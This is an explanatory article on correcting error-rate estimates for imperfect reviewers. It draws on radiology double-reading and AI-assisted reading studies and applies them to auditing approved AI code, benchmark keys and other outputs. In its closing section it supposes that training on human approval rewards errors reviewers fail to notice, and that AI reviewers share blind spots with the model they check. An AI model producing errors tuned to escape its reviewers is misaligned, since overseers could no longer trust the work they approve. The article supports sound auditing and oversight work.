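q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0528 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), which gives the true rate of 4%. The formula is undefined if *s* equals *f*. The reviewer is then as likely to flag a sound report as a faulty one, so the flags can't be used to estimate the true rate.

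The correction depends on knowing *s* and *f*, and when errors are rare, a small mistake in *f* changes the estimate a lot. The table keeps the same audit result of 5.3% and a catch rate of 60%, and varies the assumed rate of false flags.

| Assumed share of sound reports wrongly flagged | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7% |
| 3% | 4.0% |
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 6% | Below zero |

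A mistake about the catch rate changes the result less. With the false-flag rate fixed at 3%, the corrected rate is 4.9% if the reviewer is assumed to catch 50% of errors, and 3.4% if the reviewer is assumed to catch 70%. If the result is below zero, the auditor at least knows that the assumed figures can't be right for this audit.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing that starts from almost the same number. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a rate close to zero and a rate of 9% were both consistent with the data. Most of this uncertainty came from the estimate of false positives, which was based on only 32 women without HIV in a separate study.

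An audit can estimate *s* and *f* by having an expert re-read a random sample of what the reviewers have checked. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, an expert re-read 17% of the chest X-rays that a panel had assessed for signs of pneumonia. Judged against the expert, the panel caught 77.3% of the positive films and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the negative ones. About 18% of the films were positive, so correct flags outnumbered false ones. In an audit of everyday reports with a 4% error rate, a panel with the same *s* and *f* would flag more sound reports than faulty ones.

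The estimates must also be accurate for the material under review. Edwards and colleagues stress that sensitivity and specificity measured in one study have to hold in the study that uses them. For example, a reviewer's false flag rate on limb X-rays may be a poor guide to her rate on abdominal CTs.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by having experts check every flag. In the example, the experts would check about 53 flagged reports and, if they judged every report correctly, confirm 24 as faulty. The auditor would then need only the catch rate to calculate the true total, which is 24 / 0.60 = 40.

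The relevant catch rate is the share of the first reader's misses that the reviewer catches, which is easy to overestimate because these misses are harder to spot than findings in general. In the example with easy and hard nodules, each reader finds 80% of all nodules. The first reader misses 20, 16 of them hard, and the second reader finds only seven of the 20, or 35%. An auditor who divided those seven by 80% would estimate that the first reader had missed about nine nodules, less than half the true number. In Stockholm, the second readers found 95.5% of the known bleeds, but only 67% of those that the first readers had missed.

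## AI as a second reader and as a writer of draft reports

Hospitals can rarely afford to have radiologists re-read every examination, but AI software can compare every report with its images at little extra cost. People then need to look only at the cases it flags. Companies are also developing programs that write the first draft of a report, which makes the radiologist the second reader.

### From 25,104 chest X-rays to 35 misses

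In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial checking service at a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam. One program looked for abnormalities on each X-ray, and another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report. The system flagged a case if the first program detected something important that the report didn't mention, such as a nodule or a collapsed lung. Radiologists then reviewed the flagged cases in two steps.

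| Step | Who or what decided | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with a finished report | – | 25,104 |
| Image and report seem to disagree | Software | 5,289 (21.1%) |
| Report missed something relevant | Radiologist employed by the vendor | 47 |
| Miss confirmed | One radiologist at each hospital | 35 |

The vendor's radiologist dismissed 5,242 cases in under five hours, at about three seconds each. Topff and colleagues explain that most were obvious false alarms. But nobody checked the dismissals, and if 1% of them were wrong, the radiologist discarded 52 relevant misses, more than the study found.

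The hospital radiologists rejected 12 of the remaining 47. In seven cases they were not certain that the finding was there. Three findings were already known and had not changed since an earlier image, which the vendor's radiologist could not see, and two seemed unimportant. These radiologists were judging their own departments' reports, and requiring certainty favours the original reader.

The 35 confirmed misses amount to 0.14% of the X-rays. They include 25 nodules, and if radiologists had missed no others, their miss rate for nodules would be only 2%. In Heerlen, radiologists missed 19% of the lung cancers that appeared as nodules. The figure in the Dutch AI study is probably low because nobody re-examined the 19,815 X-rays that the software passed.

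When people examine only what the AI flags, the number of misses they confirm is

confirmed misses = all misses × share the AI flags × share of those the reviewers confirm

Suppose the software flagged 70% of the relevant misses and the reviewers confirmed 70% of those. The 35 confirmed misses would then imply about 71 in all. The first 70% is a guess, but not a pessimistic one, since the best program in the Stockholm head scan study detected 71% of the bleeds that the first readers had missed. The study that reported the 35 misses can't show either share, so 35 is a minimum, provided those misses are real.

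The software also couldn't detect most interpretive errors. If a radiologist mentioned a nodule but wrongly called it harmless, the report appeared to match the image.

Two earlier studies that Topff and colleagues cite found much higher rates of missed findings among X-rays reported as normal. Hwang and colleagues found relevant misses in 2.4% of 4,208 X-rays, and Kaviani and colleagues found important misses in 11.3% of 2,407. Topff and colleagues attribute their own lower rate to a stricter definition of relevance and to including every report, not just the normal ones. The second reason can explain very little, because about 16,400 of their reports were normal, and even if all 35 misses were among those, the rate would rise only to 0.2%. Most of the gap must come from the definition, the patients or how the researchers searched for misses.

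### Unreported aneurysms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one that bursts in the brain is often fatal. In *Worthwhile or Not?* (2025), Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues ran a commercial aneurysm detection program on routine brain MRI scans at a Munich university hospital. In the 854 scans from the general radiology department, consultants later identified 71 possible aneurysms. The original reports had left out 67 of them, or 94%.

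The consultants also rated how sure they were, and many of the 71 were doubtful. The program detected 63 of the 67 unreported ones. The consultants considered 14 of these certain, 15 likely and 34 *unlikely* to be aneurysms. Here is the miss rate under three definitions:

| What counts as an aneurysm | Number | Missing from the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| Certain or likely | 35 | 31 (89%) |
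| Certain, likely or unlikely | 71 | 67 (94%) |

The miss rate is very high even under the strictest definition. But about 97% of the scans had not been requested specifically to look for aneurysms, and most of the unreported bulges were between 2 and 4 mm across. Some radiologists may have noticed a tiny bulge and left it out of the report. One of the 14 certain aneurysms appeared in the original report, but the radiologist had not recognised it as an aneurysm.

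Few of the omissions would have changed treatment. Mueller and colleagues estimate that the hospital would have to run the program on 427 such scans to find one unreported aneurysm that was at least likely and for which a standard score did not weigh against treatment. That is two patients among the 854. To find them, the hospital would have to handle alerts on more than a quarter of its scans. The consultants rejected 79% of the program's 314 detections outright, and 111 of those were not on an artery in the brain.

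The consultants did not know what the original reports contained, but they could see the program's marks. When the program marked a slightly irregular artery, they may have recorded an "unlikely" aneurysm that they would otherwise have ignored. This would inflate the count of misses, the opposite of the problem in the chest X-ray study.

Unlike Topff and colleagues, they also re-read some scans without alerts. The consultants reviewed every scan with an alert and 75 randomly chosen scans, roughly 55 of which had no alert. They apparently found no aneurysms in those 55, because the five that the program missed were all on scans it had flagged for something else. This is reassuring, but with only 55 scans, the true rate of missed aneurysms in scans without alerts could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, there could be about 30 more possible aneurysms in the 577 scans that nobody re-read.

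### Interval cancers scored by AI

*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) raises the possibility of using AI to classify interval cancers without hindsight bias, because a program that scores an old mammogram has no information about what happened to the woman later.

In one study, an AI program scored the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers on a scale of 1 to 10. About a tenth of ordinary screening mammograms get each score, but a third of these (143) scored 10. Two radiologists judged that the cancer was visible in retrospect in 96 of the 143, and that the program had marked the right place in 83 of them, or 19% of all the interval cancers.

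This doesn't remove hindsight, because the two radiologists who decided what was visible knew that every woman had developed cancer. The cut-off also matters as much as it does for human reviewers. A score of 10 would flag about 10% of all women, but these Swedish centres call back only about 3%. The share of interval cancers that the program could have helped to find falls from 19% to 11% at a cut-off that flags 4% of women, and to 5% at one that flags 1%.

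*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) used a better human comparison. Three Swiss and German radiologists reviewed mammograms from interval cancer cases, mixed with 90 normal ones, without knowing where the tumours were. If any of them found a mammogram suspicious, they discussed it together. The radiologists would have sent 37 (31%) of the 119 interval cancer cases that the AI program could process for further tests. The program gave 19 of those 37 a score of 50 or more out of 100.

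Doctors had already discussed 14 of these 19 women's mammograms at the original screening, and had either dismissed the finding or failed to confirm cancer with further tests. An alert at a score of 50 would therefore have brought only five of the 37 to discussion for the first time.

The program also gave a score of 50 or more to 11 of the other 82 interval cancers (13.4%), the same rate as in women without breast cancer. Subelack and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI can identify some cancers that people can't see. They did not have the tumours' positions, so they could not check whether any of the flags were in the right place.

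The Swedish results are slightly more encouraging. Of the 260 cancers that the radiologists could not see in retrospect, 47 (18%) scored 10, compared with about 10% of ordinary mammograms. The program may have detected faint traces of tumours or responded to other features that are more common in women who later develop cancer.

A second reader is most useful if it misses different cancers from the first. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers missed by an AI program with 11 missed by human readers. The cancers the AI missed were smaller, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm for those the human readers missed. Fourteen radiologists then described the 26 cancers and agreed poorly on what they saw, with agreement scores below 0.40. However, the study included only cancers on which the program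 and at least one human reader had disagreed. Because this excluded cancers that everyone missed, the study doesn't show how often people and AI miss the same ones.

### Overlooked liver lesions

*Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested a program called LiON as an extra reader of liver CT scans. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial with 10,333 patients in routine care, in which radiologists working with the program found 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant. They amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a specialist team or led to a change in treatment.

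The 15 malignant lesions give a rate of about 0.15% of patients, close to the 0.14% in the chest X-ray study. Calculating a miss rate for liver cancer would also require the number of cancers that radiologists found without help. The 15 would be 9% of the total if radiologists had found 150 others, and about 1.5% if they had found 1,000. The trial's registration on Veeva lists a single group and an open-label design, meaning nobody was blinded. Radiologists who know that software will check their work may read more carefully than usual, or less.

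A study with an independent reference standard gives some idea of how many lesions radiologists still miss with AI help. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for 324 liver metastases in patients with bowel cancer. The researchers established which lesions were real from pathology, later CT scans or MRI. The radiologists found 62.5% of the metastases alone and 66.8% with an AI program other than LiON. Across all six, misses fell by 12%, from 729 to 645. A hospital that counted only the additional metastases found with the program would have overlooked most of the misses. LiON may well perform better, and many of the lesions in this study were small, but a count of 51 overlooked lesions is weak evidence of how many remain.

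Some studies check disagreements in both directions, including cases where the radiologist reported a finding and the AI did not. Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, compared radiologists' reports with an AI program's on 32,501 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of the scans (Iversen, 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). Specialists reviewed the disagreements, according to Respiratory Therapy. The AI was right in 23% of them, according to an earlier conference report in AuntMinnie, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*.

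If that share applies to all the scans, the radiologists were wrong on about 165, or 0.5%. This is again a minimum, because a clot that both the radiologist and the program missed would count as agreement. The radiologists had the program's results while they worked, so they could have accepted its mistakes.

### Draft reports without a human editor

When AI writes the draft report, a person has to catch the errors in it. Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, measured the quality of such drafts before anyone edited them. Their program interprets coronary angiograms, X-ray videos in which dye shows narrowings in the heart's arteries. Two cardiologists rated reports without knowing whether the program or the doctor who performed the procedure had written them.

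| Cardiologists' verdict | AI reports (174 ratings) | Doctors' reports (191 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 40% | 46% |
| Unacceptable | 24% | 12% |
| Important finding missing | 24% | 16% |
| Finding reported that was not there | 17% | 14% |

The AI's reports were unacceptable twice as often, nearly always because the AI missed a narrowing in a major artery. The difference in invented findings was small enough to be due to chance.

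Both cardiologists rated 77 of the angiograms. They agreed on whether the report was acceptable in 84% of cases, but kappa was only 0.17. These figures are consistent with at least one cardiologist rejecting about 14 reports and both rejecting only two of them. The rates of 24% and 12% therefore depend heavily on who did the rating. The comparison between the two rates is more reliable, because the cardiologists didn't know who had written each report, and random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

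In another part of the study, experts measured the narrowings in 662 angiogram studies. Judged against their measurements, the doctors' original reports had a specificity of 92% but a sensitivity of only 47%. The AI's estimates of the narrowings differed from the experts' measurements by an average of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the doctors' estimates. The two cardiologists may have rated the doctors' reports as acceptable partly because they also judge narrowings by eye.

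Harrabi and colleagues trace the AI's omissions to its threshold for reporting a narrowing, which was a calculated probability of at least 50%. In the six artery segments that accounted for the misses, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 39–62%. A lower threshold would raise sensitivity to 83–90%, but half or more of the reported narrowings would then be false. The lower threshold might still be better for a draft that a cardiologist will check, because she can quickly reject a false narrowing but has to search all the arteries again to find an unreported one.

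*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* suggests that readers may not do this. Doctors searched video from a swallowed camera for lesions and missed 13.6% of 1,550 lesions without AI and 1.2% with it. But with AI, they recorded only lesions that the program had flagged. Relying on the program did little harm because it flagged almost every lesion. If cardiologists relied on the coronary program in the same way at its 50% threshold, they would repeat many of its omissions.

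### Reports that radiologists finished from a draft

Aidoc, an Israeli-founded company whose software Northwell used, has tested finished reports. Its program First Read drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays for radiologists to complete. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration gave the chest X-ray version this designation in June 2026. The designation can speed up the agency's review but is not an approval.

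On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released results it calls preliminary from more than 20,000 examinations. Subspecialist radiologists scored each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing whether the original radiologist had used First Read (*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

| | With First Read | Without First Read |
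|---|---|---|
| CT, any disagreement | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| CT, likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray, any disagreement | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Chest X-ray, likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

With so many examinations, chance is an unlikely explanation unless one group was very small. A fair comparison also requires similar patients and similar radiologists in both groups. If the radiologists who used First Read were more skilled or had easier cases, their reports would have scored better even without it.

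Blinding the reviewers protects against favouritism towards the AI, but not against the influence of the report. If they saw the report before judging the images, all the rates in the table are probably too low. About four-fifths or more of the disagreements they recorded were likely to matter, so they probably also let many minor differences pass, as in Edmonton.

If reviewers overlooked errors equally often in both groups, First Read would still have an advantage. But they might overlook a larger share of the errors in AI-assisted reports, because a radiologist has already missed those errors in the draft. The advantage on CT would disappear if reviewers caught errors in AI-assisted reports only 55% as often as in ordinary ones. For chest X-rays, the figure is 69%. Differences that large are possible if the software and the radiologists who review its work tend to overlook the same findings.

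## Applying these designs to audits of AI outputs

Outside medicine, people now approve large amounts of AI-written code, answers and reports. Suppose a company's staff have approved 100,000 such outputs, and a manager wants to know how many still contain errors. The approval records can show only the errors that staff caught, just as a radiology report leaves out any nodule the radiologist missed.

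The manager also needs to know what approval involved. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed code changes on GitHub, have no record of human review. In open-source AI projects, human reviewers have left fewer comments per line of code since early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). An audit should therefore separate outputs that someone read from those that someone merely accepted.

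Each radiology design has a counterpart for AI outputs, with much the same biases.

| Radiology design | Counterpart for AI outputs | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of random reports | Experts re-review a random sample of approved outputs | Too low if they see the first approval or miss the same errors; too high if they count differences of taste |
| Scored peer review | Colleagues score outputs that others approved, as part of daily work | Too low, because they skip hard cases and spare one another |
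| Look-back after a cancer diagnosis | After a bug or complaint, investigators return to the approved output | Leaves out errors that never caused visible trouble; hindsight makes the rest look obvious |
| Test sets with known disease | Someone plants known errors and counts how many reviewers catch | Gives a catch rate rather than an error rate, and planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones |
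| Re-reading by AI | An AI model checks every output and people examine what it flags | Too low, because no one looks at what the model passes |

### Code that passed its tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one of the closest equivalents to a blinded second reading. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that evaluates AI models on real bug reports. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier.

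The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Without these as a comparison, METR would have attributed every rejection of an AI change to flaws in that change. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The division corrects for good changes that maintainers rejected but not for bad ones they accepted. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% would mean only 41% were good: (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10). METR showed maintainers 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and they accepted a change for only one of the 27. But a change that fails its tests is probably easier to reject than one with a subtle fault. The 68% is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either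 way, because it is based on only 47 human changes.

A rejection is a discrepancy but not necessarily an error. Maintainers rejected many changes for poor code quality, including some that worked but didn't follow the project's conventions. They rated 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so most of their objections to these were probably small.

The human changes were the only ones that people had approved before. Maintainers rejected 32% of them on a second look, a higher rate than in most studies of radiology reports. This may be partly because the maintainers were judging old code without the automated checks they normally use.

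*SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many errors remain after an expert has corrected AI-generated product labels for online shops. The expert decided the 11.1% of labels that were in dispute. The estimated error rate of the final labels, based on a 400-case audit, was 2.1%, with a range of 1.0% to 3.3%. This assumes that the expert made no mistakes. If the expert had been wrong about one disputed label in ten, the estimate would rise to 3.2%.

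### Answer keys that experts had approved

Researchers have also re-reviewed the answer keys of AI benchmarks. People wrote most of these keys, but the problem is the same as with AI outputs, since experts had approved the material and nobody knew how many errors the experts had missed.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians checked every problem, and others then re-checked a random subsample. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that about 1 in 20 of the re-checked problems had errors that needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 out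 of 350 (42%).

The benchmark grew between the two reviews, and the later review may have counted smaller errors. The hardest problems, a separate expansion set, don't explain the rise, because 38% of them needed correction or removal, compared with 43% of the rest. If the 2024 problems had the same true error rate, the second reviewers found only about one faulty problem in eight. A mathematician may need days to solve one of these problems from scratch, so reviewers probably followed the author's reasoning instead and could easily repeat the author's mistake.

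OpenAI's re-examination of SWE-bench Verified is an example of a look-back. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem for the benchmark, and OpenAI kept the 500 that passed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review of 138 of these problems, which one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers re-examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of the approved set was therefore faulty, even if the other 362 problems had no faults.

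OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, which affected the kinds of faults it found. Such a sample is likely to include tests that wrongly reject correct code, since these make models fail, but to leave out tests that wrongly accept incomplete code, since models pass them.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both. Software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while a separate review by AI agents, with a human making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%.

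OpenAI's engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the software passed, so the 34.1% leaves out any faults in those tasks. However, the engineers saw only tasks that were already under suspicion, which may have made them too quick to find fault, as with radiologists who review only cancer cases. The review included no ordinary tasks to check for this.

### What happens to code after approval

A programmer who discovers that a merged change was faulty can fix or revert (undo) it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes from five AI coding agents and from people for 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for the agent Devin, and 11.5% for people.

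These are not error rates. People may have given Codex easier tasks, and programmers sometimes fix a fault by rewriting the code without formally reverting it. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone a different change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which traced bugs to the changes that introduced them, likewise found only small differences between AI and human work.

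*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how a look-back can mislead without a comparison. At one company, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which has nothing to do with faults in the earlier code. They were busier overall, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance.

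### Errors planted in AI output

Planting errors shows how many mistakes reviewers catch, which none of the studies above measured directly. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI program's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had secretly changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers objected to 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

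Even 44% may be too high for errors in general, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that only specialists could recognise, which are hard to catch. In one video, the narrator made a real error of this kind by placing DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle. All 12 reviewers accepted this when they rated the video on their own, but the AI program flagged it.

### Judging research proposals

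Some AI outputs have no right answer that a reviewer can check them against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig et al. measured agreement by how often a researcher preferred the same proposal as the members of the other pair, whom they had not talked to.

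Researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, for which they estimate that experts agree 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices for 60% of these pairs.

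If a manager asked one of these researchers to count the bad proposals that a colleague had approved, the count would depend mostly on which researcher she asked, much as the scores depended on the radiologist when 21 of them scored the same discrepancies. Restricting an audit to confident judgements makes the count more stable but leaves out most of the material.

### An audit of 1,000 outputs

To combine these designs, the manager could pick 1,000 of the 100,000 approved outputs at random, then add 200 outputs with known errors and 200 pieces of human work that careful checking has shown to be sound. She would shuffle all 1,400 together and have two reviewers examine each one independently. A third expert would settle any disagreement.

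The manager has to define what counts as an error before the reviewers start, because the threshold can change the result as much as it did in Hofvind's study of interval cancers. For code, she might count only faults that make a program give a wrong result, and record poor style separately.

| Part of the audit | What it corrects |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The bias from examining only outputs that failed or worried someone |
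| Known errors | Errors that the reviewers miss, including those that both miss |
| Known-good human work | Sound outputs that the reviewers wrongly reject |
| Hiding the author, the first approval and later events | Prejudice for or against AI, deference to the first approver, and hindsight |
| Two reviewers and adjudication | One reviewer's lapses or unusual standards |

Suppose the reviewers, after adjudication, reject 120 of the 200 known errors, 4 of the 200 sound pieces and 44 of the 1,000 sampled outputs. They catch 60% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of sound work. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

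(0.044 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 0.041

or about 4,100 faulty outputs in the whole collection. The uncorrected rate of 4.4% is close to this only because the missed errors and the false rejections nearly cancel out.

The estimate is very uncertain. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%, mainly because the false rejection rate is based on four cases out of 200. With 1,000 known-good pieces and the same rates, the range would narrow to roughly 1.5–7%.

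If the outputs are code, it would be better to test each of the 44 rejected outputs thoroughly, which would remove false rejections from the count. If 25 turn out to be faulty, the estimate is 25 / 0.60, or about 42 per 1,000 (4.2%), with a range of roughly 2.5–6%.

This works only if the known errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch only 30% of the real errors, the 25 confirmed faults imply 83 per 1,000, twice as many. Errors that one person has already missed tend to be harder to spot than average, so the manager should use real errors that earlier approvers missed and that were found later, rather than invent new ones. Even these may be too easy, since someone eventually noticed them.

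The number of known errors also affects how carefully people look. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and taking a majority vote of seven slightly raised the miss rate. In a separate field experiment, reviewers missed fewer cancerous cells when half, rather than a fifth, of the test items they received feedback on were cancerous.

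About 17% of the items in the manager's audit contain an error, probably far more than her staff see in normal work. The 60% catch rate can still be used to correct the audit, because the known errors and the sampled outputs are reviewed together. But it may overstate how well the reviewers catch errors in everyday work. She could measure that by adding known errors to the normal approval queue unannounced, as Gordon and colleagues did with old mammograms, and removing any approved ones before someone uses them.

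### When an audit finds no errors

A smaller audit might find no errors. If 1% of the outputs were faulty, the chance that 300 random outputs contained no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even after 300 clean outputs, an error rate of about 1% is still plausible, or 1,000 faulty outputs among the manager's 100,000. In general, when an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size. For 1,000 clean outputs it is 0.3%, so even the larger audit can't rule out a rare but disastrous kind of error.

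This rule assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. For 300 clean outputs, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.7% if reviewers catch 60% of errors, and to about 5% if they catch 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer that caught roughly 20% of errors, points out that a reported error rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the reviewer independently.

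The sampled outputs also have to be independent. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors in 178 claims by an AI code-review system but declined to use the rule to set an upper limit, partly because the experiment used only eight cases and claims about the same code are likely to be right or wrong together. The manager would have the same problem if she took all 300 outputs from two or three projects.

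### Where AI outputs differ from scans

Developers often train AI models on people's approval, which rewards an error that reviewers fail to notice as much as a correct answer. The errors that remain could increasingly be the ones that reviewers are worst at spotting. Tumours, by contrast, don't become harder to see because radiologists overlooked similar ones. If this happens, known errors from an older model would be too easy to spot to be a fair test of reviewers, and the audit would underestimate how often they miss errors in the newer model's outputs.

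There is some evidence that the answers people approve of are not always the correct ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 blinded comparisons of two AI answers by more than 700 clinicians, and concludes that their preferences are a poor guide to clinical safety. It doesn't test whether training on those preferences widens the gap between preference and safety.

AI models also change faster than radiologists do. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kraishan's data end in July 2025. An error rate from either study may not apply to current models, and the manager would have to repeat her audit whenever her company switched models.

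Many AI outputs have no equivalent of a pathology result to show later whether they were right. If a company rejects a research proposal, nobody finds out whether the project would have worked. But some outputs are easier to check than a scan. A fabricated citation refers to a work that doesn't exist, so anyone can detect it by searching for the work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the AI-detection company GPTZero searched 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 100 such citations in 53 of them. Each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers, who probably hadn't looked up every reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with the same problem at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. For errors like these, an auditor can search the whole collection instead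 of a sample.

Programs can also run code and check mathematical proofs, but someone has to specify what to check. Code can pass tests that cover too little, as in SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes open mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can verify in Lean, a formal language for proofs. A proof that passes is sound, but it may prove the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the original problem into Lean.

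The manager could replace her reviewers with AI models, which could read all 100,000 outputs. The models would find errors that people miss, as they did in FrontierMath and the DNA video, but they may also overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

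Using many models helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was even higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. Choosing a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two types were often wrong about the same cases.

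Planting known errors can reveal some of these shared misses. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, and all the systems struggled with errors of omission, where something that should be in the paper is missing.
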